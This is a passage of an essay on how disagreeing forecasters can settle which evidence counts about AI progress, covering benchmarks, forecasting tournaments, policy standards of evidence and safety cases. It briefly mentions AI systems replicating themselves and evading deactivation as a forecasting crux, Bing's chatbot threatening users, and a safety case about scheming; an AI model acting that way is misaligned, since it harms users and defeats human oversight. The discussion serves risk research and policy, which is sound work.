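Two researchers who disagree about a factual premise can both be justified, just as two doctors with different test results can reasonably make different diagnoses. Justification, unlike truth, depends on the evidence a person has. Pluralism about a factual premise therefore seems acceptable as a description of where two careful people stand today, but less acceptable as a final position. Once the doctors compare results, each has to take the other's into account. Similarly, a person who learns that an equally careful critic has reached the opposite conclusion has some reason to be less confident, unless they can find the critic's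 mistake.

Pluralism is also no guide to action. A government told that two contradictory forecasts are both justified must still decide whether to prepare for the capabilities that one of them predicts.

Events will show whether the premise is true, but they will not so easily settle the dispute over which data are relevant to it. AI systems could reach a month-long horizon by the predicted date even if METR's earlier chart was no evidence that they would. Suppose the premise has a probability of 0.8 under a rule that counts such charts as evidence, and 0.5 under a rule that excludes them. If the premise comes true, the odds in favour of the first rule rise by a factor of only 1.6. If the rules gave these same probabilities to each of ten unrelated premises of this kind, and eight came true, the odds would rise by a factor of about 7.

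## Can predictions and jointly chosen tests decide which evidence counts?

Scientists have often changed their standards of evidence for good reasons, sometimes without an agreed standard to start from. The histories of drug trials and thermometers show how this can happen. In AI, forecasters who disagree have tried to speed up such changes by choosing tests together and scoring each other's predictions.

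### How facts can change a rule of evidence

In *Science and Values* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientific facts, methods and aims can each be used to correct the others. For example, a factual discovery can show that a method is unreliable or that an aim is impossible to achieve. Laudan was replying to a hierarchical view that many philosophers once held, in which scientists settled disputes about facts by appealing to methods, and disputes about methods by appealing to the aims of science. That view left scientists no way to settle disputes about aims.

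Drug trials are a good example. Doctors used to judge a drug by whether the patients who took it got better. Then they learned that many patients improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so they began to compare the drug with such a pill and hid from patients which one they were taking. When researchers found that doctors' expectations also affect the results, they hid from doctors which pill each patient was taking. Someone who had trusted the old trials could accept each new rule and still have the same aim of finding out whether the drug worked.

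Facts about AI can change methods in the same way. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the code fixes that pass automatic tests, which is a reason to have people review the fixes. Aims can change too. Someone who set out to measure general intelligence with a single number might conclude that no such number exists and settle for predicting how well a model will do a particular kind of work.

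Reflective equilibrium also allows rules to be revised, but its critics worry that people may only be rearranging their own opinions. Laudan's examples, by contrast, mostly involve discoveries that nobody could have made by reflection. His model still requires some agreement, because two people who disagree about facts, methods and aims have no shared basis for resolving any of them.

### What thermometers can teach about benchmarks

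The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang studied a harder case in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, investigators needed another way to measure temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted. Checking a benchmark against "real" capability raises much the same problem.

People first judged temperature by touch. Touch was good enough to show that liquid rises in a glass tube when it gets warmer, so they came to trust the tubes and then used them to correct touch. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but the tube will give a single reading.

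In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without assuming any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer really measures temperature, two instruments of that type should agree in the same bath. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers containing air at different densities agreed closely. This was a good reason to prefer air to mercury, though it didn't prove that air expands evenly. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the new theory of thermodynamics, and physicists used the theory to correct the air thermometer. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which an imperfect measure helps people build a theory that they then use to improve the measure.

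Something similar has begun in AI. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought that AI tools had saved them time, but measurements showed that they had lost time. Researchers could also copy Regnault's test. Two teams would build separate sets of tasks by the same rules and run the same models on both. If capability doubled every three months on one set and every nine on the other, the method would be unreliable, even if researchers disagreed about how well the tasks represented real work. METR's revision of its tasks, which shortened the measured doubling time, was a weak version of this test because METR expanded the old set instead of building a separate one.

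The comparison fails in one important respect because developers train their models for popular tests, whereas building a thermometer doesn't change water's boiling point. Two sets of tasks could agree perfectly because developers had trained for both. Temperature also turned out to be a single quantity, which capability may not be. The investigators had about two centuries to study the same water, while AI researchers get new kinds of system every year and have no theory of capability comparable to thermodynamics. Regnault's test could quickly expose a bad benchmark, but passing it would support a benchmark less strongly than it supported an air thermometer.

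### An attempt to choose the tests together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptical group consisted of two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI.

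Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's views. Most were about what would happen by 2030.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the growing response from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4.

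Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also disagreed little about whether AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, so their dispute is only indirect evidence about how a dispute over the scaling premise would turn out.

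### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues compared the candidate questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their probability for a claim. In their example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%.

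On average her estimate will stay at 20%, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. But the average size of the change is:

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points

Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a logarithmic scale, because they think that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If a person's probability moves from p to q, the size of the change is:

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

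The value of information is the average of D over the possible answers. For Alice it is 0.0045 (using base-10 logarithms). An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217, so the question is worth about 2% as much. On the plain scale, the question is worth 5.6 points out of a possible 32, or 17%. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

A question has no value of information for a person who regards it as irrelevant, since neither answer would change their probability.

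The value also depends on what the person already knows. For the training sceptic in the earlier example, inspecting how developers trained the models is worth nothing before any scores come in, but about 8 percentage points on the plain scale after ten good scores. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one crux at a time, so they could have missed questions that matter only in combination.

### Why the best shared question closed so little of the gap

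For about 40% of the pairs made up of one person from each group, the question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
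|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

A positive finding would push the two further apart, but a negative one is more likely and would narrow the gap by reassuring Yael. Overall, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to remove about 5% of the disagreement, or roughly one percentage point.

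Even this small reduction depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because people can't expect their own probability to move in a particular direction. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap is 20.9 points.

We should therefore expect a question to close a large gap only if the two sides make very different predictions about it. Suppose that one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, and both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and under 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the first puts at 1% and the second at 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, they will agree almost completely about the risk. If the participants had disagreed in this way, the project would probably have found a much better crux.

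### Different questions for different people

The two groups' most informative questions were mostly different. The table shows each group's median estimate of the risk if certain events happen by 2030. Without those conditions, the medians were about 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
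| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| Leading superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% | 0.75% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

The first row shows a nearly pure dispute about relevance. Both groups gave the solution the same 5% chance, but it would remove most of the concerned group's worry and leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. This is probably because many sceptics already felt safe for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. If someone thinks a hostile AI couldn't cause extinction by 2100, learning how to make AI friendly changes their estimate little.

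Each group's most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it makes the question a poor joint test. If alignment researchers don't become less worried, the concerned group will become slightly more worried and most sceptics will ignore the news. On balance, Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%.

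On other questions, participants disagreed about whether the same outcome should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. Ten said they would become more worried about AI if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, eight said they would become less worried, and four said they would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign of dangerous AI to come. Both of the study's groups were divided internally, so this disagreement did not follow from participants' overall view of the risk.

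Some dramatic events would barely affect either side's view. One question was whether an AI would be responsible for solving one of a list of famous mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. But the question had no value of information for the median sceptic and very little for the median concerned participant. Such a solution would be much better evidence for the scaling premise than for the claim the two groups were debating.

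People are also unreliable judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. Participants were also asked how two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, would affect their estimates. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. In a version that took about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than their estimate without the disasters. Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean is therefore more useful if people have had time to think it through.

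### How far to trust a long argument

The groups also differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics often said that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, and that long chains of events are improbable. Concerned participants often said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Counting the steps can't settle which side is right. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of one half given that the earlier ones have happened. The risk is then about 3%. If survival instead requires five things to go right, with the same probabilities, the risk is about 97%. The estimate depends on which outcome a person treats as the default and how the steps affect one another's probabilities.

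The sceptics' second objection was that such arguments have a poor history. Many people have predicted enormous changes from technologies that turned out to matter little. This makes distrust of long arguments a principle about evidence that people could apply to any subject, so they can test it.

When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on other questions too, or only on AI, which might be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the difference came from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, while people who expect continuity can point to the historical record. That seems plausible, but as a further reply noted, it doesn't make long arguments about the future more likely to be right.

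Rosenberg and colleagues suggest studying whether the groups hold the same attitudes in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast more or less accurately. A clear answer would be more useful than further debate about AI because it would bear on a rule both sides use.

### Scoring the predictions of 2022

The same institute had already collected predictions that could test some of these rules. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

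Both groups underestimated AI progress. The figures below, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
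| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030.

Each result favours the experts' outlook on AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of 2 to 4. If the four results were independent, the combined factor would be about 65. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the combined factor is probably much closer to that of a single result.

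On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. A rule such as "believe the experts who expect rapid progress in their own field" would therefore have improved forecasts about AI but worsened forecasts about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

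Two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This is some support for extrapolating trends, although the institute points out that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A different mix of questions might have favoured human judgement.

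The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. But accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk.

This result doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. If the participants were about equally skilled, much of the difference between their scores was luck, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. For example, if real skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. The scores also combined questions about AI with questions about subjects like hydrogen prices, which may have little to do with judging AI risk.

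### Later forecasts

Forecasters seem to have become better at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was nearly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test called Cybench, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. One likely reason, judging from some respondents' explanations, is that they relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend.

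A newer project surveys the same computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public every month. Its first report is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters and experts both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

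The spring survey also asked about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. So even people who had recently revised their views upwards probably still underestimated progress.

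Superforecasters now expect AI to handle eight-hour software tasks at that success rate by 2028, while experts expect it by 2030. In 2022 the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts. Their change of view suggests that many of them now consider recent progress relevant to predicting future progress, but it could also reflect what they have read or whom they trust.

Some of the panel's questions are hard to use as tests because opinion determines the answer. For example, its forecast for artificial general intelligence is about when most panelists will agree that it exists. A similar question, which asked people to predict other people's answers, caused trouble in the panel's first report. The Forecasting Research Institute revised the report after presenting that question incorrectly, according to readers' comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

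AI systems could make it much easier to test rules of evidence, because they can now make forecasts, and they can follow one rule more strictly and answer more questions than people can. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. Researchers could give copies of one system different rules, such as "always extend the trend" or "discount any argument with more than three steps", and score their forecasts on thousands of new questions.

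This would be harder for the conditional questions needed to calculate value of information. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The systems have probably improved since, but even human conditional forecasts are difficult to score, because only one of the two conditions comes true.

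### What a track record can show

A track record can test a rule of evidence only if both sides care about the outcome being predicted. Suppose a researcher who trusts benchmarks correctly predicts next year's scores by extending the current trend. A sceptic who thinks benchmarks measure only how well models do on benchmarks will rightly be unimpressed.

The two could instead use their rules to predict something that matters to both of them, such as the share of AI code fixes that project maintainers will accept in a year's time. If the believer's rule gives an 80% chance that the share will rise above some level and the sceptic's gives 40%, a rise above that level doubles the odds in favour of the believer's rule. They could repeat this for accounting, legal research and other kinds of work. Like Regnault, they could do this without first agreeing on a theory, as long as they wrote down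 their predictions and accepted the same way of measuring the result.

If a method has successfully predicted events a year ahead, that is a reason to trust its other one-year predictions. Applying it to 2100 requires another linking assumption, that the method remains reliable when predicting decades ahead. Near-term successes can't establish this assumption, for much the same reason that more benchmark scores can't persuade the training sceptic.

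A forecaster who answers yes-or-no questions might have no skill and be right half the time, might be right 80% of the time about the near future but only half the time about the distant future, or might be right 80% of the time about both. If you initially give these three possibilities probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, you expect the forecaster to be right about a distant question 57.5% of the time.

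The forecaster then gets 16 out of 20 near-term questions right. The probability that they have no skill falls to about 2%, but this record was equally likely under the other two views, so they remain tied at about 49% each. Your confidence in the forecaster's distant predictions rises to 64.7%, and even a thousand more near-term successes could not raise it above 65%.

Only questions with longer horizons can separate the last two views. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that on at least some topics experts still beat simple base rates when forecasting 25 years ahead, though their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less. This suggests that forecasting skill declines over longer horizons but doesn't disappear. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration both have many questions that resolve in 2030, which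 will show how much of that skill remains after seven or eight years.

Existing forecasting records are already useful for judging the precise version of the scaling premise, which concerns the end of 2027. They cover similar periods and often similar measures, and they support giving considerable weight to recent trends. They are much weaker evidence for the claim that AI will eventually become powerful enough to threaten humanity, because nobody has a record of predicting anything like that.

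## How can a decision rest on a premise that remains contested?

Governments and AI companies have to make decisions that depend on the scaling premise before anyone knows whether it is true. This need not stop them, because people often have good reason to act on a possibility they don't expect to come true, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance. But a government also has to justify its decisions to citizens who reject the premise or think the evidence for it is irrelevant.

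### Believing, acting and justifying an action to others

Suppose that a measure costs C whether or not the premise is true, and prevents a loss of L if it is true. If p is the probability of the premise, the measure is worth its cost on average when:

p > C/L

For example, a measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $10 billion loss is worth taking if the premise has a probability above 0.1. In an earlier example, one rule of evidence gave the premise a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.5, so people who follow either rule should support this measure. If it cost $6.5 billion, the threshold would be 0.65 and they would disagree. So a dispute over which data are relevant matters to a decision like this only if the threshold lies between the two sides' probabilities.

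That calculation may be enough for a company that risks only its own money, but a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, including where it got its probability.

### How much evidence should policy require?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments can't justify restrictions to the public by appealing to existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept that estimates of this risk may be useful to researchers and private companies. But they hold that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose large burdens on some people because of a speculative future risk.

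Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. One way is to count similar past cases, but they think no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Another is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of AI. The forecaster could also point to a good track record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores barely penalise people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule.

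That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. A rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, all about events with a probability below 1%. But skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to human extinction.

One reader objected that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if the risk can't be estimated. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle rather than a rule about evidence, and people who fear a catastrophe may reject it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against treating "speculative" risks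 as a separate, lower-priority category.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that high standards of evidence favour inaction because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. A technology can also look safe until it fails. The space shuttle Challenger made nine successful flights before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. A shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would survive nine flights 39% of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence of safety.

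Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is wrong.

Their proposal depends on the difference between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for instance by making them register their models or report incidents. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels now, because labels produce information.

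This position is closer to its rivals than it sounds. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and co-authors, but that article asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also recommends policies that generate evidence. It treats any careful, systematic analysis as evidence, because AI testing is too immature to provide anything like medicine's randomised trials.

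Such policies will help with a relevance dispute only if they produce the right kind of evidence. More benchmark scores would hardly affect the training sceptic, but an independent inspection of how developers trained their models could. Process rules can themselves depend on contested premises. Many proposals cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which assumes that dangerous models need a lot of it. Casper and colleagues concede that compute is a poor proxy for risk, but say that the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. They overlook the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody examines it.

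The blog Planned Obsolescence defended strict scientific standards in 2026, although its writer takes existential risk from AI very seriously. Courts ignore rumours even though a rumour can be good evidence by Bayes' rule, and science likewise excludes much that might be informative. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. But excluding such evidence also lets people with very different starting beliefs agree on the results. The writer expects that looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI regulation, but admits that strict standards have a serious chance of getting us killed, because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it.

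Governments could keep strict rules about what counts as evidence but require less of it for cheap or reversible measures, just as courts require much less evidence for a search warrant than for a conviction. A strong case for worrying about AI doesn't justify loosening the rules themselves, because every other group with a speculative theory could then use the looser standard too. Even if no criterion of evidence is neutral, a government still needs one that most citizens can accept.

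### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In his later work, Rawls asked how people with conflicting religions and philosophies could support the same political system. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same principles for its own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that either side would abandon if it became strong enough to win. People who disagree about AI could similarly support a measure without agreeing on the premises behind it.

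Two groups with opposing views have tried something like this. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and quickly become superintelligent. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, predicts that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. In 2025, people from both sides wrote a joint statement. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, agree that:

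- AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should be open about their safety measures, accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should employ people with the technical knowledge to follow the industry, and should watch for rapid AI progress that companies keep secret.

The AI 2027 side wants transparency partly because it thinks automated research could cause an explosion of new capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other bottlenecks to prevent one, but think transparency is useful either way.

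The agreement on measures has held up better than some of the shared predictions. All five writers expected that AI systems would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on their own in early 2029. OpenAI's models were already producing groundbreaking mathematics in 2026, but that doesn't weaken the case for audits.

Such a consensus mostly covers measures that seem worthwhile on either side's view of the risk. It leaves open whether governments should restrict AI development, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. The two sides also disagree about whether people could control superhuman systems whose goals conflict with ours, so they may want very different safeguards later. A consensus among these five people also doesn't bind anyone else. Someone convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares would consider audits far too weak, and some developers would find them a burden.

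The five also agree that human-level AI in the next decade would not be a normal technology, so they could decide now what governments should do if it seems close. They would then need to agree on what counts as a sign that it is close. The AI 2027 side treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks reveal little about whether AI can do real jobs. An if-then agreement therefore doesn't avoid the dispute over which data are relevant, but the two sides can try to settle it before much depends on the answer.

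### Belief and plausibility

A single probability can hide the difference between evidence against a claim and a lack of evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) recommends that experts report two other numbers. Belief measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

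Lohn's example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. Write C for the share of sides that you know have a star, N for the share that you know don't, and I for the share you are ignorant about:

- C = 1/6, N = 2/6 and I = 3/6
- Belief = C = 1/6
- Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I = 4/6
- Probability = C/(C + N) = 1/3

The probability of 1/3 depends on the assumption that stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the ones you have seen. This is a linking assumption, like the assumption that future AI systems will resemble current ones. You can calculate Belief and Plausibility without it, and the gap between them shows how much depends on the hidden sides.

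The same notation can show what two people disagree about. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the concerned group's estimate of the risk was about 250 times the sceptical group's. Lohn shows that both groups could still have had the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
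| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

With these numbers, the groups agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for such numbers. Lohn thinks it more likely that the concerned group had a higher C and the sceptics a higher N.

Belief and Plausibility also suit the training sceptic, who gave a 20% chance that a benchmark is linked to real ability. Lohn treats a witness who is 80% reliable as a reason for 80% Belief in what they say, but not for 20% Belief in the opposite. If we treat a long run of good scores as a witness that is 20% reliable, the sceptic's Belief in the scaling premise is 0.2 and the premise's Plausibility is 1. The Plausibility of 1 shows more clearly than a probability of 0.556 that the sceptic has no evidence against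 the premise.

The method becomes less clear when analysts combine several opinions. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on how the analyst handles conflict between them:

| Meaning of the remainder | Treatment of conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | There is none | 0.32 | 1 |
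| "There will be no catastrophe" | Discard it and rescale (Dempster's rule) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Count it as ignorance (Yager's rule) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each assigns the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour. Lohn accepts that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts may be no better at judging Belief than probability. Lohn's main aim is to communicate uncertainty more clearly.

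Even exact values for Belief and Plausibility would not settle what to do. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.1, a Belief of 0.0005 counts against it and a Plausibility of 0.9985 counts in favour. Someone who wants strong evidence before acting will look at Belief, while someone who fears a catastrophe will look at Plausibility. Choosing between the two values requires a further rule.

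### A precautionary principle

Precautionary principles allow a decision to rest on a premise that remains contested. A well-known version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that if serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further, calling for precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect.

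In *Applying Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer used reflective equilibrium to find a better version of the precautionary principle. She started with the Rio and Wingspread principles and checked how well they fitted a set of judgements about precaution, some of them about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. She then compared each revised principle with rivals.

Several of the rivals draw on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the earlier example, the worst outcome is a $1 billion cost with the measure and a $10 billion loss without it, so maximin favours the measure. But it would still do so if the measure cost $9 billion and the premise had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited maximin to realistic threats, and to cases where people have no reliable probabilities,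 face an unacceptable outcome and care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. Rechnitzer considered a principle of this type and eventually arrived at one that uses rights to decide which harms take priority.

Rechnitzer didn't decide on the result in advance, and the case study shows that the method can make progress on a practical question. But she justified a rule for action, not a factual premise. The simulations of reflective equilibrium also suggest that someone who started with different judgements might end up with a different rule.

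People must agree that a threat is realistic to apply a precautionary principle to it, but they don't have to believe it will come about. A sceptic who gives benchmarks no weight may deny that the threat from AI is realistic, as nearly everyone would for an alien invasion. The principle can also support opposite policies. If unrestricted AI development could lead to a catastrophe, and restricting it could lead to a different one, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, then precaution alone doesn't favour either policy.

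### Safety cases

For a decision about a particular AI system, a developer can write a safety case, which sets out step by step, with evidence, why the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators and companies already use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a safety case has to state its assumptions and show why its evidence is relevant and sufficient, which a collection of test results doesn't do.

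Suppose a developer argues that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon because it failed every test of that ability. This assumes that the testers got the model's best performance and that the tests covered the important steps. A safety case has to state assumptions like these, which link the evidence to the conclusion, so that reviewers can challenge them one at a time.

A safety case can also include the scaling premise. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvements from better prompts and tools, and has to write a new case once the system exceeds that allowance. Critics can argue that the allowance is too small without settling what AI will be able to do in 2040.

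A safety case also reverses the burden of proof that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, because it treats a system as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. It doesn't establish who should carry that burden or how much risk is acceptable. Critics say that safety cases can create false confidence. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence that they do.

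In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way, based on Elgin's philosophy, to check whether a safety case reflects real understanding. They ask whether the case's parts fit together (internal coherence), whether evidence and facts support it (tethering), and whether it agrees with other sources or can explain why it differs (external coherence). They also look for "pathological coherence", where a case is coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts or dissenting views.

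Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, with four people playing domain experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks. They started from Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming, but it didn't transfer well because it covered only use inside Google and only severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion in damage. The robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

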